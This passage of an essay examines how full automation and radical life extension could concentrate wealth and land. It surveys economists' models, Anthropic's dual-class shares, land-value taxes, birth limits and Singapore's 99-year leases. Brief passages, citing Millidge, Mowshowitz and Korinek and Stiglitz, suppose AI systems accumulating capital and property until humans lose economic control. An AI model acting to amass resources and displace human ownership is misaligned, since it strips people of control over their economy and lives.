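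For people born later, the only difference between a dynasty and an immortal owner is that a dynasty needs an heir, so at least one newcomer in each generation takes over the shares and decides how to use them. If Vera lives on, her daughter may inherit at 155 instead of 55, but she is only one person. Joseph's children would not inherit Vera's shares at either age. Half of each French generation will inherit less than €70,000 over their whole lives, while the top 1% of heirs receive an average of €4.2 million after tax.

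## Trammell and Patel on an economy where machines do the work

For most of modern history, people who inherited nothing could still do well, because wages rose as the rich accumulated machines. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, published in December 2025, Trammell and Patel argue that full automation would end this. Unless governments redistributed wealth, nearly everything would eventually belong to the people who were richest when full automation arrived, or to their heirs.

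### Why accumulating machines has raised wages

As long as machines need people to run them, machines and workers are complements, like hammers and hands. As the rich buy more equipment, each piece earns less and each worker earns more. Trammell and Patel also compare capital to water in a desert. Suppose a few families own every oasis and sell 100 barrels a day at $10 each, for a total of $1,000. Any one family can earn more by digging another oasis, but if they all dig, the price falls. At 400 barrels and $2 each, they earn only $800, and most of the benefit goes to the people who drink the water.

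Robots that can work without people and build more robots would stay useful as they multiplied. Their owners' income would keep growing faster than wages.

Economists measure the difference with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. If wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of equipment and firms respond by using 20% more equipment per worker, *σ* is 2. Workers and machines are gross complements when *σ* is below 1 and gross substitutes when it is above 1. In the usual formula for output, with *K* for capital and *L* for labour, the ratio of capital income to wages is proportional to

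(*K*/*L*)^((*σ* − 1)/*σ*)

The table starts from a capital share of 30% and adds machines while the technology and the number of workers stay the same.

| *σ* | Capital share with twice the machines | Capital share with 1,000 times the machines |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18% | 0.04% |
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 38% | 93% |

Piketty thought that *σ* had been above 1 for centuries. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, but that his account will hold in the future. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that machines do not easily replace workers, at least in the United States. Most inventions save labour, which suggests that labour has been the scarce input. If machines could already multiply without workers, each invention would have permanently raised the growth rate, but the leading economies have grown at a roughly steady rate for centuries. Their prediction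 therefore depends on *σ* rising well above anything economists have measured for a whole economy.

### How unequal incomes could become

If all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, incomes would be as unequal as wealth. In the United States the Gini coefficient for income would rise from 0.42 to 0.75, the level it would have if a quarter of the people shared all the income equally and the rest had none.

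Trammell and Patel expect income inequality to go higher because poor and rich people own different things. Housing makes up about half of the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and an ordinary house contributes nothing to making robots, chips or energy. Company shares should earn far more, but 42% of Americans owned none in 2022. Trammell and Patel suggest that the Gini coefficient for income might settle at about 0.95, the level it would reach if 5% of people split all income equally. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

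Even the 0.95 figure is based on the assumption that everyone saves the same fraction of their income and earns the same return. In fact the rich save a larger fraction and earn higher returns, and some of the best investments are closed to everyone else. Between 2000 and 2025, private companies' share of American corporate capital grew from 8% to 19%. One reason is that outsiders find it hard to value a company whose main asset is secret technology, and only large investors can pay experts to examine it. Trammell and Patel add that companies go public partly to reach more investors, and would have little reason to do so if a few people had nearly all the money.

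Poor countries would lose their main way of catching up with rich ones. Over the past 75 years the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest, because their underused workers became much more productive once they had modern equipment. If machines no longer need workers, each country's income per person will stay roughly in proportion to the capital it started with. If growth no longer brought poor countries closer to rich ones, their governments could hardly take over more of the cost of a treatment for ageing, which is what donors expect them to do for HIV treatment as their economies grow.

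Fast growth would help anyone who had saved a little. Trammell said on Patel's podcast in June 2026 that if machines were productive enough to replace most work, interest rates would probably be very high too, so modest savings would go a long way. Joseph has $240,000 and spends $30,000 a year. At a return of 12.5% after inflation, he could live on the interest forever. But if returns took four years to rise, he would have spent about half the money by then and would need a 25% return to do the same. The quarter of Americans who have no wealth, or whose debts exceed their assets, would gain nothing from high returns on savings.

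### What long lives add

Large fortunes have rarely kept growing for centuries, because wars destroyed them, heirs squandered them or foundations spent them. Trammell and Patel think these interruptions could disappear if AI made the world more stable and gave people more control over the wealth they leave behind, especially if owners never died. The fee tail once gave owners this kind of control by forbidding heirs to sell an estate, which kept it within the family. Most Western countries abolished it one or two centuries ago.

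Estate taxes take little from the largest fortunes today, so a very long life may matter less for avoiding those taxes than for keeping the same careful saver in charge. Suppose Vera and a neighbour have equal wealth and both earn 10% a year. Vera reinvests nine-tenths of her income, so her wealth grows by 9% a year. The neighbour reinvests half, so his grows by 5%. After 25 years she has about 2.5 times as much as he does, and after 125 years more than 100 times. If she died after 25 years, her heirs would have to be as frugal as she was for the gap to keep growing at that pace.

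Attitudes to risk would also matter more. If a gambler has a 60% chance of winning each even-money coin toss, staking 20% of their wealth each time makes it grow fastest in the long run. This is an example of the Kelly rule. A gambler who stakes half will almost certainly lose nearly everything in the end, despite the good odds. Trammell and Patel note that if everyone saves at the same rate and can buy the same investments, people who roughly follow the rule will eventually own almost everything. Luck can hide the difference between a good rule and a reckless one over 25 years, but it is much less likely to do so over several centuries.

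If people live longer, those without capital could wait longer to get any. At present, young people save from their wages, own some capital by the time they retire, and leave the next generation with more equipment to work with. Without wages, the young have nothing to save and must wait for gifts or an inheritance. A daughter who inherited at 155 instead of 55, and died at 185 instead of 85, would spend the extra century waiting and still have only 30 years to enjoy the money. Trammell and Patel think people could become orders of magnitude richer in their last two or three decades than they had ever been before.

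That assumes people still die roughly in order of age. If the treatment stopped ageing, so that people died mostly of accidents, a daughter would be as likely as her mother to die in any given year. Half of all daughters would then die before their mothers, and only one in three would outlive both parents, so most people would never receive what their parents left.

Parents would probably respond by giving more while they were alive, as Trammell and Patel expect. But a 120-year-old daughter who lives on her mother's gifts would depend on her mother's goodwill, perhaps for another century, as Joseph would depend on Vera's charity.

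### Starting a company

A person without money can sometimes overtake the rich by founding a company. In Masny's account, longer healthspans would help poor people move up, and a century of good health should give someone like Joseph time to try many times. Trammell and Patel expect this turnover to end "when the entrepreneurs are pieces of capital, owned and passed down".

Other writers on AI have explained why. Rich people struggle to turn money into results because talented people are rare, hard to recognise and often unwilling to work for somebody else. Jeff Bezos had billions of dollars when he founded the rocket company Blue Origin in 2000. SpaceX began two years later with much less money and soon achieved far more. But an investor can run as many copies of a capable AI as there are chips for, without giving it a share of the company. A fund could then start hundreds of companies without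 human founders.

For now, AI makes it easier to found a company, since a small team can do work that once needed many employees. This opportunity may therefore grow before it disappears, and people who are young and healthy during those years would have an advantage that later generations never get.

### Whether wages would disappear

The economist Brian Albrecht accepts that capital's share of income might rise but doubts it would reach 100%. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), he points out that workers' share falls to zero only if machines replace labour perfectly, or if capital keeps growing faster than labour for ever.

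Capital can keep growing forever only if one more machine always earns enough to be worth buying. Its earnings must cover both the return savers want for waiting, perhaps 3% a year, and the machine's loss of value. If AI chips lose 30% of their value each year because better ones keep arriving, a new chip has to earn more than 33% of its price a year, however many chips there already are. Otherwise investment only makes up for lost value, and capital's share of income might settle at 60, 70 or 80%.

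The evidence on obsolescence is mixed. Patel noted in June 2026 that Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, cost more to rent than it had three years earlier, even though much better chips had come out. Growth in demand had more than offset the chip's obsolescence. But this example covers only one product during a shortage, while Albrecht's condition has to hold forever.

Still, his middle case would give the richest a much larger share of income from capital. If the richest 1% own a third of all capital, their holdings bring them about 23% of all income when 70% of income goes to capital, compared with about 10% when 30% does.

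Albrecht also objects to the progressive tax on capital that Trammell and Patel propose. Suppose savers insist on earning 5% after tax and the state takes half of all income from capital. Machines must then earn 10% before tax, so investors build fewer of them, and workers with less equipment produce and earn less. Some of the tax that Vera appears to pay would come out of Joseph's wages while he still has a job. The objection applies to the transition, since there are no wages to cut once nobody earns one. It also depends on machines making workers more productive. If a robot were about to replace Joseph, a tax that delayed it might help him.

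Alex Imas, who directs work on the economics of advanced AI at Google DeepMind, thinks wages could survive for another reason. On Patel's podcast he described a "relational sector" of jobs in which customers value the involvement of a human being. A doctor might leave every test and form to machines and still be paid to deliver the diagnosis. In one experiment, Imas and colleagues sold an art print for real money. When only one copy existed, people paid much more if they thought a person, rather than AI, had made it. They paid much less for the human print when there were 500 copies, while the price of the AI print did not change. If machine-made goods became so cheap that people had all they wanted, spending could shift to goods and services valued for human involvement.

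Trammell replied that a Mongolian economist of the distant past might have predicted that people would get all the horses, yogurt and yurts they wanted and spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead people invented new things to buy, and singers still receive a tiny share of spending.

Longer lives weaken Imas's argument. Some owners never seem to have enough, and those who keep investing will in time own more than those who spend on concerts and personal doctors. Patel's example was Mark Zuckerberg, who could take his wealth out of Meta and spend it but prefers to have the company build more data centres. When Imas pointed out that the great industrialists of the past built libraries, Patel answered that they did so because they were going to die. Imas accepted that "a lot of stuff changes" in his account if people live for ever. In the past, a few insatiable owners did not take over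 the economy because their money passed to others when they died. Without death, a few such owners might be enough to push workers' share of income towards zero.

### Whether today's owners would stay on top

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* that owning most of the capital before an economic revolution does not guarantee owning it afterwards. Before the Industrial Revolution, landed aristocrats held most of the capital in Europe and controlled its politics. They seemed well placed to profit from industry because it needed huge investments, but within one or two centuries they had lost their dominance, in many countries without violence.

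Millidge argues that the new wealth came from factories, mines and railways, many of them founded by newcomers who started with a small loan and reinvested their profits. Landowners did not know which sites would suit a factory, so they could not charge industrialists the full value of the land. Someone who had bought a share of every existing business would still have missed much of the growth, because the businesses that grew most did not exist yet.

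Small losses of this kind add up. If the original owners capture 99% of the new wealth in each generation of companies, they still hold about 95% of everything after five generations. If they capture half, which Millidge thinks is closer to the truth, they hold about 3%. To keep his share, a duke who lived from 1750 to 1950 would have had to move his money from land into canals, then railways, then oil, and he could not have known when to move it just by living longer.

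It may be easier to keep up now. A modern owner can buy an index fund, which holds shares in hundreds of companies, and may soon have AI advisers better than any human. Patel suspects that the Rockefellers' descendants would be trillionaires if their ancestors had been able to buy such funds and leave the money there. The comparison with the aristocracy is most convincing if the new companies stay private and closed to small investors. Even then, Joseph would not gain what Vera lost. The wealth would go to new founders or, in Millidge's account, to AI systems that trade and build up their own capital.

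Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, regards this as the main problem with the debate. In *Dos Capital* he says that the prediction of extreme inequality follows from its premises by "basic math", but that several of those premises are unstated and unlikely to hold. The prediction assumes that humans stay in control of machines cleverer than they are and still own most of the capital, that governments can collect taxes, and that everyone respects property rights on an enormous scale. If AI systems may own property, he expects them to end up with nearly all of it, because they will invest better than people do.

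If he is right, Vera's shares would protect her no better than Joseph's pension protected him. The question of how to divide the machines fairly between Vera and Joseph arises only if people still own the machines.

Mowshowitz also accepts the premises for the sake of argument, but he worries that the wealth of others would become power over him. If it did not, he would happily live in a world where he never aged and had a thousand times his present wealth while other people owned galaxies. He warns that without redistribution people who lived by their labour would starve, but he thinks a very small tax would support everyone in such a rich economy. He criticises the heavy inheritance tax that Trammell and Patel favour because he expects the very rich not to die, leaving no inheritances to tax.

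### Automation models from 2026

Even a large rise in total wealth can leave poor people worse off, as a model by Erhan Bayraktar, a mathematician, illustrates. In *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026), he compares an economy's long-run state with and without automation. Households are either high-skilled or low-skilled, sometimes move between the two, and can save but cannot insure themselves against losing income. In his optimistic case, automation makes the economy much more productive and benefits skilled workers most:

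| | Without automation | With automation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 2.540 | 4.144 | +63% |
| Total consumption | 1.246 | 1.474 | +18% |
| Average wage of low-skilled households with little wealth | 0.671 | 0.496 | −26% |
| Average consumption of those households | 0.844 | 0.702 | −17% |

Poor low-skilled households lose because they live mainly on wages and own too little capital to share in the gains. The figures compare two states of an economy, so they do not follow the same families over time. Bayraktar chose the numbers to illustrate what could happen, not to forecast it. In his pessimistic case, total consumption falls by half.

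The poor households in the model do badly even though they plan for an unlimited future and have endless time to save. But in the optimistic case, a low-skilled household becomes high-skilled after just under three years on average. Joseph has no such prospect, so a model built around him would probably show a worse outcome.

Inequality might also rise and then fall. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) argues that AI raises inequality at first, but that the effect fades if production still needs human thinking, because the return on AI then falls towards zero. If AI can fully replace human thinking, its share of output may rise sharply until shortages of chips and robots hold production back. Inequality may temporarily rise above its later level, since ownership of AI is more concentrated than ownership of other machines. Someone with a century of healthy life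 ahead could wait for the peak to pass if they had an income until then.

In Leonard Wossnig's *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), some households persistently earn better returns than others, and the wealth distribution becomes stable only because people die and poorer newcomers replace them. Without a wealth tax, the Gini coefficient for wealth settles at about 0.63. This is lower than the current American figure, so the comparison between policies is more informative than the level. Wealth taxes reduce the coefficient to about 0.15, but an income tax that funds a basic income leaves it nearly unchanged. A treatment for ageing would slow the turnover that stops wealth from concentrating further.

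Wossnig also distinguishes countries that own AI from countries that import it. In a country like Britain, companies pay foreign owners about an eighth of output in fees for the use of AI. Foreigners reinvest the money, and their share of the country's capital rises towards about 70%. If the fees grow as automation spreads, that share approaches 100%. If Joseph lives in Leeds and Vera in California, a British tax on residents' wealth would not apply to her shares, even if the British government wanted to pay for his treatment. Wossnig finds that Britain would have to tax the fees before they left the country.

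Some goods would stay expensive even if machines made others cheaply. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026) models an economy with an automated good and another good in fixed supply. When the automated good gets cheaper, people may buy so much more of it that they spend no less on it, and the owners of the scarce good gain nothing. If people already have enough of the automated good, they spend the savings on the scarce good, and its owners earn more. A person's share of the scarce good then depends on both their money and the scarce assets they own.

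Making one kind of ownership more equal can make access to a scarce good less equal. Suppose money and scarce assets count equally toward a person's share of the good. Vera has 80% of the money and 20% of the scarce assets, and Joseph has the reverse, so each gets half of the good. If a reform divides the scarce assets evenly and leaves the money alone, Vera's share rises to 65% and Joseph's falls to 35%.

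### Who owns the AI companies

When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% of it, a non-profit foundation about 26%, and employees and other investors the rest. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, whose shares anyone can buy. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public.

Trammell had become more hopeful about small investors by June, when he told Patel that private companies still made up well under 20% of the value of American companies, excluding tiny ones, and that OpenAI and Anthropic would probably go public before long. Savers also own part of the AI companies through other firms. Fortune (2026) reported estimates that Amazon's stake in Anthropic was in the mid to high teens as a percentage, so a saver who holds one millionth of Amazon indirectly owns roughly a sixth of a millionth of Anthropic. Amazon recorded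 a pre-tax gain of $16.8 billion on the stake in the first quarter of 2026.

Anthropic's filing keeps that kind of ownership well apart from control, as Nick Lichtenberg explains in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). The main types of share divide income and votes as follows:

| Holder | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A company belonging to the seven co-founders (one Class F share) | None | 50.1% on almost everything |
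| Long-Term Benefit Trust (one Class T share) | None | Elects a majority of the board |
| Public investors, and the founders' own Class A shares | Yes | At most 49.9% between them |
| Amazon, Google and other business partners (Class N) | Yes | None, unless the law requires it |

Anthropic also planned to give employees a class of stock with tie-breaking votes on some issues, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026).

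Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a fund for public benefit, so it has roughly 17 billion shares. The founders hold about 240 million each, or about 10% of the company together. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, which would leave them together with about 2% of the company and the same 50.1% of the vote.

The founders have chosen to separate the two, and a government could end up doing the same. If it taxed away most of the founders' shares and divided them among people like Joseph, those people would receive the dividends, but the founders would still decide how to vote the Class F share. Anthropic warned in the filing that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. Lichtenberg reports that 41% of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025 also had more than one class of stock, compared with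 about 10% over the previous 45 years. Investors have some reason to accept this structure, because technology companies with several classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years.

The founders lose control once the company has had fewer than three of the seven for 90 days. Ageing would normally cause this within several decades. If the founders died only in accidents, had a life expectancy of another 200 years each, and never left for any other reason, their control would last about 220 years on average. The trust's power has no end date, but its trustees change. Two of the four current trustees, Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs, joined in 2026.

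## Land, and people born after it is all owned

People who dislike how the founders of an AI company run it can, at least in principle, start a rival, but they cannot create a substitute for the land along a river. As Vera and other owners reinvest, the number of machines grows, and some of the new ones could go to Joseph without anyone giving theirs up. The amount of land hardly grows, so Joseph can get a plot only if somebody sells it, gives it away or dies.

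Suppose a town has 1,000 plots that change hands only when their owners die. If owners hold a plot for 50 years on average, about 20 plots change hands each year. If owners stopped ageing and held their plots for 1,000 years on average, about one would. Real owners also sell when someone offers more than the land is worth to them. But only death makes every owner give up land whatever the price, and life extension would make death rare.

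### What happens when machines run short of land

In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2017) model machines that can do exactly what workers do. If the machines need only equipment to work with, and factories can make both, the economy can keep growing just by building more machines and equipment. In the simplest version, the machines compete with workers, but investors also add enough equipment to keep each worker as productive as before. Wages therefore stay the same, while workers' share of income shrinks towards zero.

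The result changes if production also needs something that nobody can make more of. Suppose 100 people farm 100 plots, and output is the square root of the product of the number of plots and the number of workers, human or machine. Half of all income then goes to labour and half to land.

| Machine workers | Output | Wage per person | All human wages | Income of machine owners | Income of landowners |
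|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.50 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 300 | 200 | 0.25 | 25 | 75 | 100 |
| 9,900 | 1,000 | 0.05 | 5 | 495 | 500 |

By the last row, the economy produces ten times as much and each person earns a tenth as much. The machine owners seem to do almost as well as the landowners, but they have to build and replace 9,900 machines, and rivals will keep adding machines until each one earns only enough to cover its cost. Korinek and Stiglitz conclude that the owners of the scarce input, which here is land, end up with all the surplus. In that economy, Vera would be better off owning farmland than shares in a robot maker.

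The formula used here keeps land's share at half. If other inputs are poor substitutes for land, its share rises over time, and growth comes to depend on inventions that get more out of each acre.

Scarce land can hurt workers even if their wages don't fall, because they need somewhere to live. Korinek and Stiglitz give the example of a city where rich people take the homes near the centre and workers move to cheaper ones at the edge and spend more of the day commuting.

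The same feature makes the losses easy to repair. Landowners did nothing to earn their gain, and taxing it doesn't reduce the amount of land. In the second row of the table, they gain 50 and workers lose 25, so a tax that took half of the gain would restore the workers' income and still leave the landowners richer than before. Korinek and Stiglitz therefore think automation can benefit everyone if governments can collect such a tax.

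### Enhancement, and land that nobody may sell

Korinek and Stiglitz also consider a more distant future in which people can buy improvements to their own minds. Human intelligence now varies within a fairly narrow range. If it came to depend on ability to pay, the richest people could become many times more productive than everyone else. They would have a strong reason to keep buying, since other rich people would overtake them if they stopped. Everyone else would have to make do with improvements whose patents had expired, and the faster the technology improved, the further these would lag behind the newest ones.

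They compare this with health care, which some countries treat as a basic right and others provide largely to those who can pay. Life expectancy in the richest countries is about two-thirds higher than in the least developed, they report, and in the United States the gap between rich and poor has widened, partly because of expensive new treatments. They expect societies to differ just as much over enhancement. The comparison suggests that access would be a political choice, as it was with HIV drugs. But enhancement differs from a treatment for ageing because a better mind might earn Vera the money for the next improvement, whereas an extra century does not by itself make her a better investor. A better mind might not earn her much, though, if machines already outperform every human mind, enhanced or not.

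In the extreme case, Korinek and Stiglitz say, enhanced people would be like a separate species, and everyone else would face the same problem as if AI systems had begun to act and own things for themselves. At first ordinary people would gain, because the newcomers would produce a great deal and mostly want materials such as silicon that few people need. As their numbers grew, the newcomers would bid up the price of land and energy until people with little income could no longer afford them. The human population could decline without anyone starving, because many people would decide they could not afford the space and education they wanted for children.

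Korinek and Stiglitz suggest protecting people through the land they already own, as a kind of human "reservation". If the law forbade people to sell this land to AI systems, they could go on living on it however high its price rose. Without the ban, they would be tempted to sell. They may be less patient than the machines, and a buyer who can earn more from a field will offer more for it. For energy, which people use up, the equivalent is a permanent right to a certain amount each year. Another option is an income that rises with the prices of land and energy.

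Joseph would face both temptations if Vera were the buyer. His savings will last eight years, while hers are growing, so she can wait. A plot he was not allowed to sell would guarantee him somewhere to live for his extra century, but it would not pay for his treatment, and he could not exchange it for a home near his children.

The larger difficulty is that the rule protects whoever holds the land when it takes effect. The fee tail similarly kept land in aristocratic families. If every living adult received a plot they could never sell, and then stopped ageing, a girl born sixty years later would have no plot and could not buy one at any price. To provide for her, plots would have to return to a common pool when people died, or shrink as new people arrived. An income tied to the prices of land and energy avoids this problem because a government can pay it to anyone who is born.

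### How much income land earns now

Land is a small part of the modern economy if the value of urban locations is left out. Trammell and Patel estimate that owners of natural resources receive about 5% of world income, a share far lower than in the distant past, with few signs of a recovery. Pasture in Montana costs about $920 an acre, so the price of the median American house would buy more than 400 acres of it. Most of the value of a city plot comes from being near other people. The 5% excludes this value, and the share is much higher with urban land included.

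This is consistent with Korinek and Stiglitz, who describe what happens once machines have multiplied until land runs short. Trammell and Patel expect much the same eventually. They think the resource share will probably rise to 100% if people fill the world with solar panels and robot factories, but it may stay low for a long time first.

A period that seems long to Joseph, who doesn't have the treatment, might fall well within Vera's life. People now use well under 1% of the energy that reaches Earth from the sun. If their use doubled every ten years, it would grow a thousandfold in a century. An owner who bought cheap desert at sixty and lived to 185 could see it become the most valuable thing in the economy. A person born in the year she bought it would never have been able to buy it at the old price.

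### Locke and George on what newcomers are owed

John Locke, the 17th-century English philosopher, gave the classic defence of owning things that nobody made. He argued that people own their labour, so someone who gathers acorns or picks apples in a wild wood comes to own them by doing that work. He added the condition that there must be "enough, and as good, left in common for others". Taking a drink from a river wrongs nobody, because the next person still has a whole river. Locke thought that the first farmers also met the condition, because plenty of good land remained.

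The girl born sixty years later finds no land left, so the condition seems to fail in her case. Robert Nozick saw that it then fails for everyone. If Vera took the last free plot and left the girl with none, Vera was wrong to take it. The person who took the plot before hers was then also wrong, because that left Vera with nothing she could rightfully take, and so on back to the first farmer. Nozick therefore used the weaker limit in his water hole example, that owners must not leave others worse off. By that standard, the girl has no complaint if she grows up with a good income in a rich economy. If she has neither land nor wages, she may well be worse off than someone who could at least have gathered acorns.

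Henry George, an American journalist, argued in *Progress and Poverty* (1879) that the rent of land belongs to everybody. He wanted owners to keep their land, and to buy, sell and bequeath it as before, while the public took the rent in tax. He thought buying the owners out would be unjust and seizing the land unnecessary. By land George meant "all natural materials, forces, and opportunities", so his argument also covers minerals and sunlight.

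George distinguished land rent from the income on what people build. If Vera puts up a greenhouse, she keeps the income from it, and the public takes only what the bare plot would rent for. Trammell and Patel say this is hard to apply, because nobody prices a farm separately from its irrigation system. They still see two advantages in a land tax. A tax on machines discourages people from building them and sends investors to other countries, whereas a tax on land does neither. A land tax also reaches owners who live abroad. Britain could not tax Vera in California through a tax on its residents' wealth, but it could tax any fields she owned near Leeds.

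Unlike a pension, a tax on land rent lowers the price of land for newcomers. If a plot rents for $5,000 a year and buyers want a 5% return, it sells for $100,000. If the state takes 80% of the rent, the owner keeps $1,000 a year and the plot sells for $20,000. If the state takes all of the rent, the bare land sells for nothing, and anyone who can pay $5,000 a year can have it. A newcomer then no longer needs a fortune or an inheritance to get started. If the state also divides the revenue equally, each person's share covers the rent on an average plot from birth.

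The usual complaint against Henry George's land value tax is that someone who paid $100,000 for land last year would lose most of it when the tax came in. The complaint is weaker if owners live for centuries. Today, the owner who would bear the loss has often bought the land from someone who made the profit and has since died. With much longer lives, the people who lost from the tax would more often be the ones who had gained from rising land prices.

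The amount the tax can raise is a harder limit, because nobody would want to own land if the tax took more than its full rent. In the economy of 1,000 people who share $100 million a year, 5% is $5 million, or $5,000 each. That would roughly double the income of someone in the poorer half, who gets $4,600 from capital, but the total would still be far below the $30,000 a year that Joseph spends. Taxing the land under cities and business parks would raise more. Trammell and Patel think this advantage would shrink as capital became freer to move, since the owners of factories that could go anywhere would not pay extra for a particular site.

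If the same economy grew tenfold and land's share stayed at 5%, the tax would pay each person $50,000, enough for Joseph to live on. The machine owners' income would also have grown tenfold. A land tax could give everyone enough in a very rich economy, which might satisfy a sufficientarian. But Trammell and Patel are right that it would not keep inequality down while most income went to the machines' owners.

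It would also leave owners in possession of their land. Vera could keep the best beach in the country for 500 years as long as she paid the rent on it, and she could pay even a high rent because her machines earn far more.

### Whether longer lives crowd out new ones

Some people object to life extension on behalf of those who would never be born. If the world can support only a fixed number of people, each extra year one person lives takes the place of a year someone else could have lived. At a steady population of 10 billion, an average lifespan of 80 years leaves room for 125 million births a year, 200 years for 50 million, and 1,000 years for 10 million.

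Many philosophers doubt that someone who never exists can have a complaint. John Danaher, on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, follows Roberto Mordacci in separating justice towards people who are not yet alive from justice between groups born at different times who live alongside each other. Danaher thinks longer lives raise no new problems for the first kind, because whether we owe future people a decent life is much the same question however long they live. But if we live longer, more of those future people will live alongside us, and the second kind of justice will apply to them too. Someone born 100 years from now would normally never meet Vera. With the treatment, Vera is still alive when that person is looking for somewhere to live, and still owns the land she might otherwise have left to strangers.

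A common reply to the objection is that birth rates are falling anyway. *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five* (2025) reports that critics of the Gates Foundation's work on malaria expected it to cause overpopulation. But as malaria deaths fell, birth rates fell even more, and population growth slowed. Korea, Italy and Japan have shrinking populations and some of the longest life expectancies in the world.

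Recent forecasts support the first half of this reply. The United Nations (2024) expected the world's population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. In *Terra Incognita*, Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick (2026) estimate that the global birth rate has probably already fallen below replacement level, with the steepest falls in low- and middle-income countries. They expect the population to peak in 2056, according to *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (Aris, 2026).

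But these forecasts assume that people will keep dying at roughly the usual ages, and the evidence from Japan and Korea covers lifespan gains of only years or decades. A treatment that postponed the world's 60 million deaths a year for a century would add about 6 billion people to the population, not counting births.

In one of the projections John K. Davis made with the demographer Shahin Davoudpour, which Davis describes for ORBITER, a billion people live for 150 years on average and have 1.5 children per woman, as in much of Europe. The population triples in 125 years and then stays at 3 billion.

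The tripling is easy to reproduce. Suppose a starting population of one billion is all born at once, and each generation is three-quarters the size of the one before, has its children at 25, and dies at 150.

| Years from the start | People alive (billions) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 |
| 50 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 3.1 |
| 125 | 3.3 |
| 150 | 2.5 |
| 200 | 1.4 |
| 250 | 0.8 |

The population shrinks instead of leveling off. Once the first generation dies, each new one is too small to replace it, and within 250 years fewer people are alive than at the start. Any population with so few children must eventually shrink unless its members never die. The count also overstates the rise, because many people in a real population of a billion have already had their children. The falling birth rate therefore solves the problem in the long run, but only after a crowded period that could last two centuries.

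A shrinking population would help newcomers in one way, because when deaths outnumber births, more plots come free each year than there are babies to receive them. But who gets the plots depends on inheritance, and a few rich families could still take them all.

### Davis's choice between longer life and children

Davis proposes a policy he calls Forced Choice because he does not want to rely on birth rates falling by themselves. Under it, people can have the treatment or as many children as they like, but not both. He projects that if people lived 150 years and women had half a child on average, the population would grow by a third and then decline.

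Davis defends the policy with Mill's harm principle, because overpopulation would harm people who could not afford the treatment or did not want it. He adds that people who take the treatment have accepted the limit attached to it, since they could have had a normal lifespan without one. They might answer that being made to choose is itself a harm, because they want both the treatment and freedom from the limit. Davis replies that not getting what one wants is not enough to count as a harm, or a law against drunk driving would harm drivers who like whiskey.

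The argument that people accept the limit is the weaker part of the case, because anyone who refuses it gives up a century of life. Joseph might agree just to avoid an earlier death, as a man in a burning house would agree to any price for a ladder. Davis can reply with his suggestion that nobody has a right to more than a normal lifespan, in which case a person who refuses loses nothing they were entitled to.

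In *Life-extension and the malthusian objection* (2005), Davis also argues against banning the treatment to prevent overcrowding. Even if only a minority wanted it, a ban would probably take more years of life from them than the majority who did not want it would live in total. Reason's *Radical Life Extension and the Problem of Malthusian Hells* describes one of his examples, in which a ban reduces the total years lived by a small population by 200 out of about 8,500. That is about 2%, so modest changes in the assumptions could reverse the result.

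People may also not value lives by adding up the years. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* reports a survey of 198 British people who chose between imaginary future worlds. In one question, 69% preferred 2 million people living for 100 years to 64 million living for 75, although the second world contains 24 times as many years. The preference for fewer, longer lives began to reverse when lifespans reached 150 years. Like Davis, the respondents favored longer lives up to a point, but most did not judge the worlds by total years as he does.

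A practical objection is that governments would probably fail to limit births, which would make life extension wrong after all. Davis and Davoudpour reply to this objection in *Life Extension and Overpopulation* (2022). China limited births for decades, but many people regard its one-child policy as an unjust intrusion, and the government did not have to track who had taken a drug.

Forced Choice would reduce the number of newcomers without improving the position of any of them. Vera could comply with the policy by having no children and still keep every field along the river for a thousand years. Whether any of the land ever changed hands would matter more to the few children who were born.

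### Homes that go back to the state

Singapore already has a form of ownership that ends on a fixed date. More than 90% of its people own their homes, according to the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy (2019), but most of those homes are public flats that the Housing and Development Board sells on 99-year leases. Since 1967 the state has also sold all land for private housing on leases no longer than 99 years. *A home for everyone* (gov.sg, 2024) explains that the leases are meant to let the government recover the land and build for later generations. Canberra also has 99-year leases, and Hong Kong sells homes on 50-year ones.

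When the lease ends, the flat goes back to the HDB, the land returns to the state, and the owner's home is worth nothing. 99.co's *Are HDB flats 99 year time bombs* notes that no public flat's lease has ended yet. Stacked Homes' *Will my HDB flat be worth 0 when the lease expires* reports that the leases on some private homes in the district of Geylang have ended, and that the state took those homes back.

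The value does not fall steadily. If a home's rent never changes and buyers want a 3% return, a lease is worth this much compared with owning the home for ever:

| Years left | Value compared with permanent ownership |
|---|---|
| 99 | 95% |
| 60 | 83% |
| 30 | 59% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 0 | 0% |

A government that sells a 99-year lease gives up only about 5% of the price it could have charged for permanent ownership, and it gets the land back for people not yet born. At a higher rate of return, which Trammell expects under full automation, it would give up almost nothing. Someone who buys an old flat on such a lease, however, can lose money quickly.

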